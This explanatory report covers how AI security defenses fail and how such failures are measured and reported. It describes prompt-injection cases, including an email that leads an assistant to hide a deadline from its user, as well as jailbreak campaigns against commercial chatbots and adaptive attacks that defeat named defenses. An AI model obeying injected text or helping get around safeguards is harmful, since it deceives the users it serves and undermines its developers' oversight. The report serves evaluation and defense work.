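# Failed AI Defenses: How Often They Are Reported, Why They Go Unreported, and What Reporting Changes

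## What is a failed defense, and who can report it?

In AI security, a defense is any method for stopping people from misusing, deceiving or exploiting an AI system, or for protecting people from the system. Defenses include training procedures, filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs, and a few lines of instruction placed before the user's text. A safeguard is a defense that runs in a product or service. Researchers have proposed defenses for well over a decade, and many did well in their authors' tests but badly in someone else's. A negative result is a finding that a method did not do what its makers intended or claimed. A break is a demonstration, usually by an outsider, that a defense fails under conditions its authors said it would withstand.

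### The three problems

Most of the defenses discussed here address adversarial examples, jailbreaks or prompt injections.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a car's vision system may label an altered image of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, even though a person still sees a stop sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among the well-known cases.

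A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Suppose a school sets up a tutoring chatbot to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil who gets the chatbot to write out a full solution has jailbroken it. Most research on jailbreaks concerns more harmful outputs than this.

In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, with no firm boundary between them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark a deadline reminder as read and leave it out of the summary.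 The assistant complies, and the user gets a summary that omits the deadline.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. People often confuse the two, as the programmer Willison (2024) has complained, and NIST's glossary uses "prompt injection" broadly enough to cover text the user types. The narrower usage is more helpful here because the distinction affects reporting. A jailbreaker knows that the safeguard failed but may not want to mention it, while the victim of an injection may not know that anything happened.

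### Threat models

Judging whether a defense failed requires knowing what it was meant to withstand. A threat model specifies this, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

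For image classifiers, the threat model can be exact. The attacker wants a wrong label and may change each pixel by only a small amount, commonly 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Anyone can check whether an altered image obeys the limit and whether the label is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have no such exact threat model. The attacker may type anything, and "harmful output" is a matter of judgment, which researchers often leave to another language model that also makes mistakes. Two competent teams can therefore disagree about whether an attack worked.

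Security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, following a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography called Kerckhoffs's principle. The defender may keep only a small secret, such as an encryption key, that is easy to replace and hard to extract.

Attackers must also follow the threat model. If a team claims resistance to one type of alteration and a critic defeats the defense with another, Carlini and colleagues do not count the result as a break, though they consider it useful research because it shows that the defense may have limited practical value.

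### Static and adaptive tests

A static evaluation tests a defense against a fixed list of known attacks that were written without reference to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one made after the defense is complete, by an attacker who exploits knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model. In practice, the attacker tries something, watches how the defended system responds, revises the attempt and tries again.

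The two kinds of test can give very different results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, ran both against an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded on 11% of tasks, while the strongest attack developed for that model succeeded on 81%.

Static tests can also hide differences between defenses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares two prompting methods on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A "self-reminder" states a safety obligation, and "spotlighting" asks the model to treat part of its prompt as data rather than instruction. Fixed prompts got past the self-reminder 8.0% of the time and spotlighting 7.0% of the time, a difference well within chance. An adaptive attacker got past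 the self-reminder 16.3% of the time and spotlighting 31.3% of the time. A buyer relying on the static figures might well have picked spotlighting, which the adaptive attacker defeated about twice as often.

A low success rate for static attacks may have nothing to do with the defense. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense installed, and the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time. The rate would have been near zero with any defense added to that model.

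Results from adaptive attacks also need caution. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack did worse than the static one in a few places, mostly against defenses that were already weak. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defenses with low static rates, but it measured the static rates on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, so part of the gap comes from the selection. An attack described as adaptive may also be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen defenses that had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

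### Counting success

Both of the field's main measures are fractions:

- Attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts, or, counted by task, tasks on which the attacker succeeded ÷ all tasks tried.
- Robust accuracy = inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack ÷ all inputs tested.

Robust accuracy depends on how a tester combines the results of several attacks. If two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap, accuracy is 70% under either attack alone. A real attacker would use whichever attack works on each image, which lowers accuracy to 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting this way, so that an image counts as correct only if every attack on it fails.

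The problem with attack success rate is the choice of denominator. Suppose a filter screens messages to a chatbot. Its developers test it on 100 known attacks, it blocks 99, and they report an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker then attempts 50 forbidden tasks, with up to 100 tries at each, rewording between tries. If the attacker learns nothing from the refusals and each try has an independent 1% chance of success, all 100 tries at a task fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds on about 63% of the tasks, or 32 of the 50. If the attacker learns from the refusals and the chance per try rises to 3%, the success rate per task becomes 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, which is 48 of the 50.

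Both reports about this filter are true. It blocked 99 of 100 known attacks, and it blocks 97 of every 100 tries by an adaptive attacker. That attacker still succeeds at almost every task, because one successful try per task is enough. The result on known attacks supports the claim that the filter catches attacks already in circulation. Someone who claims that it keeps determined people away from forbidden material needs to report the share of tasks at which an adaptive attacker succeeds, along with the number of tries allowed.

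*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to published work. A jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. That paper drew 392 responses per request for its own jailbreak and picked the most promising, but drew only one for the rival.

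The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that tasks are equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. When CAISI increased its attempts at each of five tasks from one to 25, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate would have risen to practically 100%. Some tasks must therefore have had a much lower chance of success than 57%.

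Failures in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe can be counted by attempt or by harmful behavior. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but they produced 13 of the 37 harmful behaviors in the final results. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and they produced all 37. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers seldom have, so the organizers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

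A test in which no attack succeeds has limits too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep the risk of a false pass below 5%. With 100 prompts, the tester would see no failures more than a third of the time. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the system will receive in use, but a list of old attacks does not resemble the attacks of someone who has studied the defense.

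### Who knows first

Negative results arise in four settings, and the route to the public differs in each.

Sometimes a team's own method does not work, and nobody else learns of the experiment unless the team describes it in a paper, an appendix or a blog post. Where researchers write up successes more readily than failures, the literature suffers from publication bias. Some papers do partly disclose such failures. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, describes in an appendix an attempted adaptive attack in which the attacking program received no signal to improve from in most of the configurations tested. *RAISED* states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

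A failure is easiest to make public when an outsider breaks a published defense. The attacker knows first, and may tell the defense's developers or the affected company before describing the break in a paper or competition report. Because the original claim is also in print, readers can compare the two. The details may still be restricted. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, gave the complete data to the British and American government institutes, and publicly released 95 attacks on one open-weight model that had not worked on any closed model.

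When a defense fails a company's internal test, employees and any outside testers the company invited know about it. The usual place to report the failure is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing. Kaur notes that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before release. But the company largely chooses what to include, and it does not have to disclose a safeguard that its engineers tried, found inadequate and dropped before launch.

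When a deployed safeguard fails, the attacker may be the only person who knows. Victims may find out late or never, since a successful prompt injection can leave the assistant's final answer looking normal. The company may spot the failure in its logs or hear of it from a customer. The public depends on the company, a victim, a journalist or an independent researcher to report it. As Rando and colleagues observe, companies patch their models without announcing it, so when an attack stops working, an outside researcher can't be sure what changed.

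### Three grades of failure

"The defense failed" can mean that it was ineffective, weaker than claimed, or useful but breakable. Telling these apart requires three attack success rates: the rate the authors claimed for the defended system, the rate a strong attacker achieves against it, and the rate the same attacker achieves with the defense removed.

A defense is ineffective if removing it makes no difference. Nasr and colleagues found this to be true of Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether incoming text has diverted a model from a small test task. Their attack made the model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, which is comparable to the accuracy with no defense.

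A defense is weaker than claimed if it works to some extent, but less well than its authors reported. PIGuard, another detector, let through none of the static attacks in *AutoDojo*'s tests, but Nasr and colleagues beat it 71% of the time with an adaptive attack. They beat three similar detectors more than 90% of the time, so their description of PIGuard as "somewhat more resistant" is fair.

Calling a defense "useful but breakable" is a judgment about its value, and it can apply even if its authors never overclaimed. Detectors take few resources to install and stop some careless or unskilled attackers, so Nasr and colleagues would keep them as one part of a larger system. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial testing before release is worthwhile even without any guarantee, since closing off many routes can make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers will put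 in.

A defense's grade can depend on the test. In the Llama experiment above, an adaptive jailbreaker succeeded against spotlighting 31.3% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger search against it in a prompt-injection setting and succeeded more than 95% of the time. People can therefore call spotlighting useful or worthless, depending on which result they cite, without misreporting anything.

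Researchers also disagree about how modest a defense's claim may be. *RAISED* treats adaptive attack as a separate question, and under its stated threat model a successful adaptive attack would not count as breaking the defense. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to attackers who ignore the defense as "an absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying an attacker unaware of it. Their position is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to install a defense, since real attackers can go outside the threat model.

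## How often do published defenses fail when outsiders test them?

Since 2017, a few groups of researchers have tried to break batches of published defenses. In the five main re-tests, they attacked 52 defenses and got past 50. Those counts are a poor guide to defenses in general, because the researchers chose which defenses to attack and had more reason to write up a successful attack than a failed one.

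### Image classifiers, 2017–2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Six did much worse than people had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

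One of these methods retrains a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, adding an eleventh class for adversarial examples. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the retrained network caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored the defense. But an attacker who took the defense into account succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than the first attacker did.

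The next re-test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on an effect called gradient masking. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

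An attacker building an adversarial example usually starts with the gradient, a list with one number per pixel. Each number shows whether making that pixel brighter or darker would push the model toward a wrong label. The attacker changes the image slightly, computes a new gradient, and repeats. Gradient masking makes the gradient useless without removing the images that fool the model. The attack program gets stuck and the tester records a high robust accuracy, but an attacker can still find those images another way.

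Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones followed by four zeros. Because a tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, an attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the pixel, even though a slightly bigger change would alter the row. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to decide how to change the image, then tested the changed image against the real defense. The designers had reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone, but the new attack reduced it to 0%.

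Other defenses masked the gradient with randomness. One team randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and the strongest attack they tried left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed a stronger attack, which would cover more of the possible random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to zero.

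Testers can check for signs of gradient masking. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, and an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed. If either expectation fails, the attack is probably stuck. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported such a failure for a version also trained on adversarial examples. The full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, while images built to fool a different model cut it to 67%.

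Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defenses that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Most of the defended models were no more accurate under attack than an undefended one. Gradient masking still appeared in k-Winners Take All, a defense designed to disrupt the gradient. Several other teams had optimized their own attacks for a quantity that did not track whether the model would make a mistake, so even perfect optimization could have failed to find one. Twelve of the thirteen teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

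### Language models, 2025

The two later re-tests concern language models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against prompt injection, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and extra training. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each defense. One detector had flagged 61% of the original injections, but it flagged 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

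This was a small experiment, with 100 test cases and two models of seven and eight billion parameters, and the attacker had full access to both the agent and the defense. Zhan and colleagues also built several of the defenses themselves from general descriptions, so a failure may be partly due to their version. They point out that the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the original attacks did against undefended ones, which succeeded 56% and 9% of the time on the two models. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the defenses reduced the adaptive attacks' success rate, because the original attacks were weaker.

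Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defenses from four families.

Prompting defenses such as spotlighting and prompt sandwiching add text to what the model reads. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded against these two defenses as rarely as 1% of the time, but the same search-based attack beat each of them more than 95% of the time. A third prompting defense, RPO, adds text optimized to prevent jailbreaks, and it failed up to 98% of the time.

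A second family of defenses trains the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same benchmark. They succeeded in every case they tried against the other two defenses of this kind, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

Filters, the largest group, are separate models that screen text for attacks. The group consists of PIGuard and the three weaker detectors mentioned with it earlier, including Google's commercial product Model Armor.

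The remaining two defenses depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One is Data Sentinel, the ineffective detector described earlier. The other, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading, not the user. An attack that didn't use knowledge of MELON's design succeeded 76% of the time, and an attack that used it succeeded 95% of the time.

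Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the twelve defenses by running the same automated search against the same models with and without the defense. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Defense | Static attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
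|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI detector | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

MELON and PIGuard both appeared perfect against static attacks. On Gemini, only PIGuard made adaptive attacks much less successful, but the agent then failed nearly half of the ordinary tasks it could complete without PIGuard.

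The results for GPT-5 Mini are less bleak. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47% without any loss on ordinary tasks, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses make a model no more robust. With 80 scenarios, a gap that size is unlikely to come from the choice of scenarios alone, but it could come from luck in the search for attacks, which they ran only once per scenario and which varies a good deal from run to run. They believe attacks with a larger budget would also succeed against GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, but they did not test this.

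They then ran a contest in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes on 40 challenges, some with a defense and some without. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether a defense was running. Together, the participants beat every challenge. They and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The participants as a group succeeded on all of them, and the search on 69%. The group had an advantage in numbers, though. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them.

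The contest figures also show that a defense can make each attack less likely to succeed even if a large group of attackers eventually breaks it. With MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of submissions that succeeded dropped from 11.1% to 0.4%. Some of these comparisons, however, are not good measures of a defense. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that can only block text should not help an attacker, so the share probably rose because different people made the attempts or because they had learned from earlier ones.

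Nasr and colleagues note several limits to their results. They followed each defense's original test procedure where they could, so rates for different defenses are often not comparable. They gave the attacker ample computing power and did not try to measure how much effort it takes to break a defense. They also say that no experiment of this kind can prove a defense robust, since the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

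### From the counts to a failure rate

| Re-test | Defenses tested | How the attackers chose them | Original claim or earlier result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors of adversarial examples | Every method in the first seven papers on detectors | Detectors can tell adversarial examples from natural images | Attackers evaded all 10; 5 added no robustness, 3 a little, 2 only on simple images |
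| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 defenses for image classifiers | ICLR 2018 papers claiming robustness under full access, except those with proofs | Varied; up to 80% robust accuracy for thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 6 broken fully, 1 partly; 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defenses against adversarial examples | Papers from three leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas | Robust accuracy well above the re-test result | Attackers got past all 13; most did no better than an undefended model |
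| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 prompt-injection defenses | A "representative and practical subset" | No common claim; original attacks succeeded as rarely as 12% of the time on the weaker agent | Over 50% attack success against all 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses | Recent defenses covering four families | Near-zero attack success for most | Over 90% attack success for most |

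Fifty failures out of 52 is 96%, but the samples do not support applying that rate to all published defenses. None of the five teams drew defenses at random from everything in print, and some of their choices favored defenses they could expect to break.

The 2018 re-test is the easiest to correct because it covered one conference and lists the defenses it left out. Two of these came with mathematical proofs, and a third was claimed to work only against attackers without full access. Including them brings the total to twelve defenses, seven of which are known to have failed. The failure rate for that conference would be 58% if all three omitted defenses had held and 83% if all three had failed. One of the seven broken methods arguably should not count, since its authors said they had not intended it as a defense.

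Nasr and colleagues similarly excluded "plan-then-execute" defenses, in which an agent chooses its actions before reading any untrusted material, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They say so openly, and it was a reasonable choice given a testing budget. But a sample that leaves out the defenses an attack cannot beat will have a high failure rate.

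Publication adds to the problem because one working attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while a failed attempt shows very little, perhaps only that the attacker lacked skill or patience. If attackers tried 100 defenses, broke 60 and wrote up only those 60, a reader would see 60 breaks and not know about the other 40 attempts. Testing in batches partly guards against this if the team reports the whole batch. Athalye and colleagues reported the two defenses that survived, and Tramèr and colleagues state that they published their results for every defense they initially selected.

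The five samples are not independent either. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of the re-tests, so the counts partly measure what one unusually experienced attacker and his collaborators can do. Both 2025 teams tested Protect AI's detector and the method of repeating the user's request, so there are fewer than 52 distinct defenses. "Failed" also covers a range of results, from a detector that added no protection to one that still blocked 29% of attacks.

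Carlini and Wagner's sample comes closest to a fair one, since they chose papers by date and not by how weak the methods looked. Even if their ten detectors had been a random draw, ten failures out of ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as low as 74% (0.74^10 is about 5%). That rate would still be very high, but it would apply only to detectors of adversarial examples in 2017.

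Judging by the re-tests, if designers claim a defense is robust based on their own experiments, a skilled attacker who knows the design and spends serious effort on it will probably break it. This has held for image classifiers and language models, and for defenses that work in very different ways. Nobody knows what percentage would fail among the many published defenses that no skilled outsider has attacked.

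### What has held up

The most important defense to survive testing in 2018 was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to label the resulting images correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy its designers had claimed. Later attempts to do the same with less computation, by training a model on a fixed collection of old attacks, have done badly. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when developers generate new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they used.

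The protection is also modest. On a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly, while the adversarially trained network labeled 47% correctly under attack. Developers have to run an attack at every step of training, which was difficult with large image collections in 2018. A network trained to resist one type of alteration gains only limited resistance to others.

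Adding another defense can make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained the combined model against an attack that was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the combined defenses they examined.

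The other defense to survive re-testing in 2018, a variant of adversarial training, held up largely because its claimed accuracy was so low. The reported figure was about 16% against alterations half the usual size, where ordinary adversarial training achieves over 70%. Passing a re-test means only that the original claim was accurate, so a weak defense can pass.

Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's label for a given image. If the proof is right, even new attacks can't succeed within that limit. The proof doesn't cover larger changes or different kinds of change, and designers usually give up some accuracy on ordinary images to get it. Athalye and colleagues left certified defenses out of their study, so their results aren't evidence for or against these defenses.

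Plan-then-execute defenses offer something comparable for language-model agents. If an agent decides to read three emails and write a summary before it opens any of them, text inside an email cannot add another step, such as sending money. But many useful requests can't be planned this way. An agent told to do whatever the latest email from the accountant asks has to read the email before it can plan. Nasr and colleagues say these defenses suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

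### Deployed safeguards in 2026

A commercial chatbot usually has several safeguards, and the company can change them at any time. Breaking a published defense in a laboratory therefore doesn't show how well such a system will resist attacks. Two outside tests from 2026 provide more direct evidence.

The nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models in July (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced tester put together another 500. The team used these jailbreaks to ask the models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

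The researchers found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, or about one in 16 attacks, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about one in 56. The researchers estimated that finding one cost $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The experienced tester did far better, with 385 of 500 attacks succeeding on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

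FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two stronger models, if one exists. It also claims that the $58 attack on Grok worked in every area tested, which goes beyond the technical report. A jailbreak needed to work in only one area to count, and even the experienced tester found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

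The good result for Claude and GPT applies only to static attacks. Timm and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks because they took too many resources to run at that scale, but they acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their automated scoring also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

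In another FAR.AI test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that the testers made directly, but three attack strategies succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time, according to *Security Stress Test*. Testers have also broken stronger safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with most of the leading AI companies, Davies reported that the testers had found jailbreaks for every frontier model they examined. Davies also said the work had become much harder as companies put more engineering into their safeguards.

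The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that investigators obtained feasible attack plans from all four in under 12 hours each. Two of the plans involved explosives and two involved the electrical grid. The safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but the chatbots put together in hours what GAO says would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

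Readers cannot tell from the published results which chatbot produced which plan. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned each chatbot a scenario and a letter from A to D. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

GAO got past all four chatbots and FAR.AI got past only two, but their tests measured different things. GAO ran its tests some months earlier, so it may have faced older models. Its investigators needed only one usable plan from each chatbot and could keep trying after a refusal, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks and required each one to work on most of the requests in an area. A safeguard could therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still fail GAO's. GAO's test is more relevant to the risk from one determined person with a few hours to spend, although it covered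 only one scenario per chatbot and doesn't provide a success rate.

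## How often do researchers report their own failures, and what stops them?

Nobody has counted the defenses that researchers tried and abandoned, so the share that became public is unknown. Researchers do publish some failures. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a model.

A few fields can count their unreported failures. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a social science study by Franco and colleagues that started from a set of funded experiments instead of published papers. Researchers had never written up about two-thirds of the experiments with null results. AI security has no comparable list of experiments. A team can test a defense for a week and drop it without leaving any record, so the available evidence is indirect.

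### What authors disclose

In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured how openly security researchers discuss weaknesses in their own methods. They collected 72 papers that depended on a language model, published at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half used models for security work such as finding bugs, and the rest studied the security of the models themselves.

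The team looked for nine pitfalls, including data leakage, where a model may have seen the test data during training, and letting a model grade results without anyone checking the grades. Fifteen researchers reviewed the papers, with two rating each paper independently and then comparing notes. They took 25 of the 648 ratings to a larger group. Whenever they judged a pitfall to be present, partly present or likely present, they also recorded whether the paper's authors had discussed it.

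All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found. They discussed 60% of the cases of unchecked grading by a model, 21% of the cases of data leakage, and none of the cases of three other pitfalls. One of those three, "model ambiguity", is failing to identify the exact version of a model, and it affected 62 papers. An author who noticed the omission would normally just add the version number, which removes the pitfall, so a discussion rate near zero is to be expected. Without model ambiguity, the overall rate rises to about 21%.

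An undisclosed pitfall is different from an unreported failure. A pitfall is a flaw in how a team did its study. The team may be unaware of it, and the results may be right anyway. An unreported failure is a result that the team left out after testing a defense and seeing that it didn't work.

Many of the ratings were also inferences. Of the 47 papers with data leakage, 27 were rated only "likely" to have it, for example because the test data was public before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues tested whether seven models had memorized one prominent public dataset and found no sign that any had trained on it. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid because many companies don't disclose what their models were trained on.

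A pitfall such as leaving out the model version can still hide a failure. The same set of attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next. If a team tested a defense on the earlier version and wrote only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers could greatly overestimate how well it would work on the later one.

Conferences can make authors write about weaknesses, but they have less control over what the authors admit. ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing, began requiring a "Limitations" section in late 2022. Fewer than 10% of papers had included one before, and 98% did at the first conference under the new rule. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, checked against human coders, to classify the contents of 16,067 of these sections.

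By 2025, over 65% of the sections mentioned limited scope, such as having tested only small models. Admissions of poor results were much rarer, appearing in 7.5% of long papers at ACL and 12.2% of short ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Authors also put a statement of strong results just before a limitation more often than random ordering would produce. In 90 papers from 2025, the section contained no explicit limitation, sometimes because the authors had presented limitations as ideas for future work.

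These figures cover all of language processing, and Thaeprasit and colleagues point out that they capture what authors say, which may differ from what is true. Many of the papers that admitted no poor results may have had none. But the rule evidently led authors to write a lot about scope and much less about things that didn't work.

Navaie (2026) reviewed ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. This was a pilot in which one person classified the papers. With so few papers, the true share citing an independent check could be as high as 28%.

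### How positive is the literature?

If researchers rarely publish failures, most published results should be positive. The most careful count in machine learning comes from fluid mechanics, a field far from security. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that tried to solve equations from that field more efficiently with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. Of 82 papers, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, four that it did worse, and two that the results were similar or varied. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

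There is good evidence that the 93% success rate overstates how well the methods work. Of the 76 successful papers, 60 compared their method with a weak baseline, such as an outdated numerical method or one run at needlessly high precision. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, the standard method outperformed the new one in seven. A weak baseline inflates these results much as a weak attack inflates the results of a defense.

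They also found a case where the true answer was already known. The physics-informed neural network, a popular technique, is much slower than standard methods at this task, and McGreivy and Hakim argue that its users know this. In a random sample of 60 papers on the technique, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract and 12% mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 papers claiming success, 80% put it in the abstract.

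This is close to direct evidence that authors left out a known bad result. Some may have done so only because they saw no need to repeat what everyone in the field already knows. It's unclear how far the figures apply to AI security, where defenders face an opponent who adapts.

Broader counts are less informative. Oh (2026), in *Position*, searched the abstracts of papers at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 for the phrase "state-of-the-art". At many of these conferences, more than 30% of abstracts claimed state-of-the-art performance. That shows how common strong claims are, but a paper can report a success without using the phrase.

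### The arithmetic of publication bias

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, a 2012 paper on comparing methods, gives a simple example of publication bias. Two teams find that a promising idea works and publish, while eight others get negative results and don't, so readers see only the successes.

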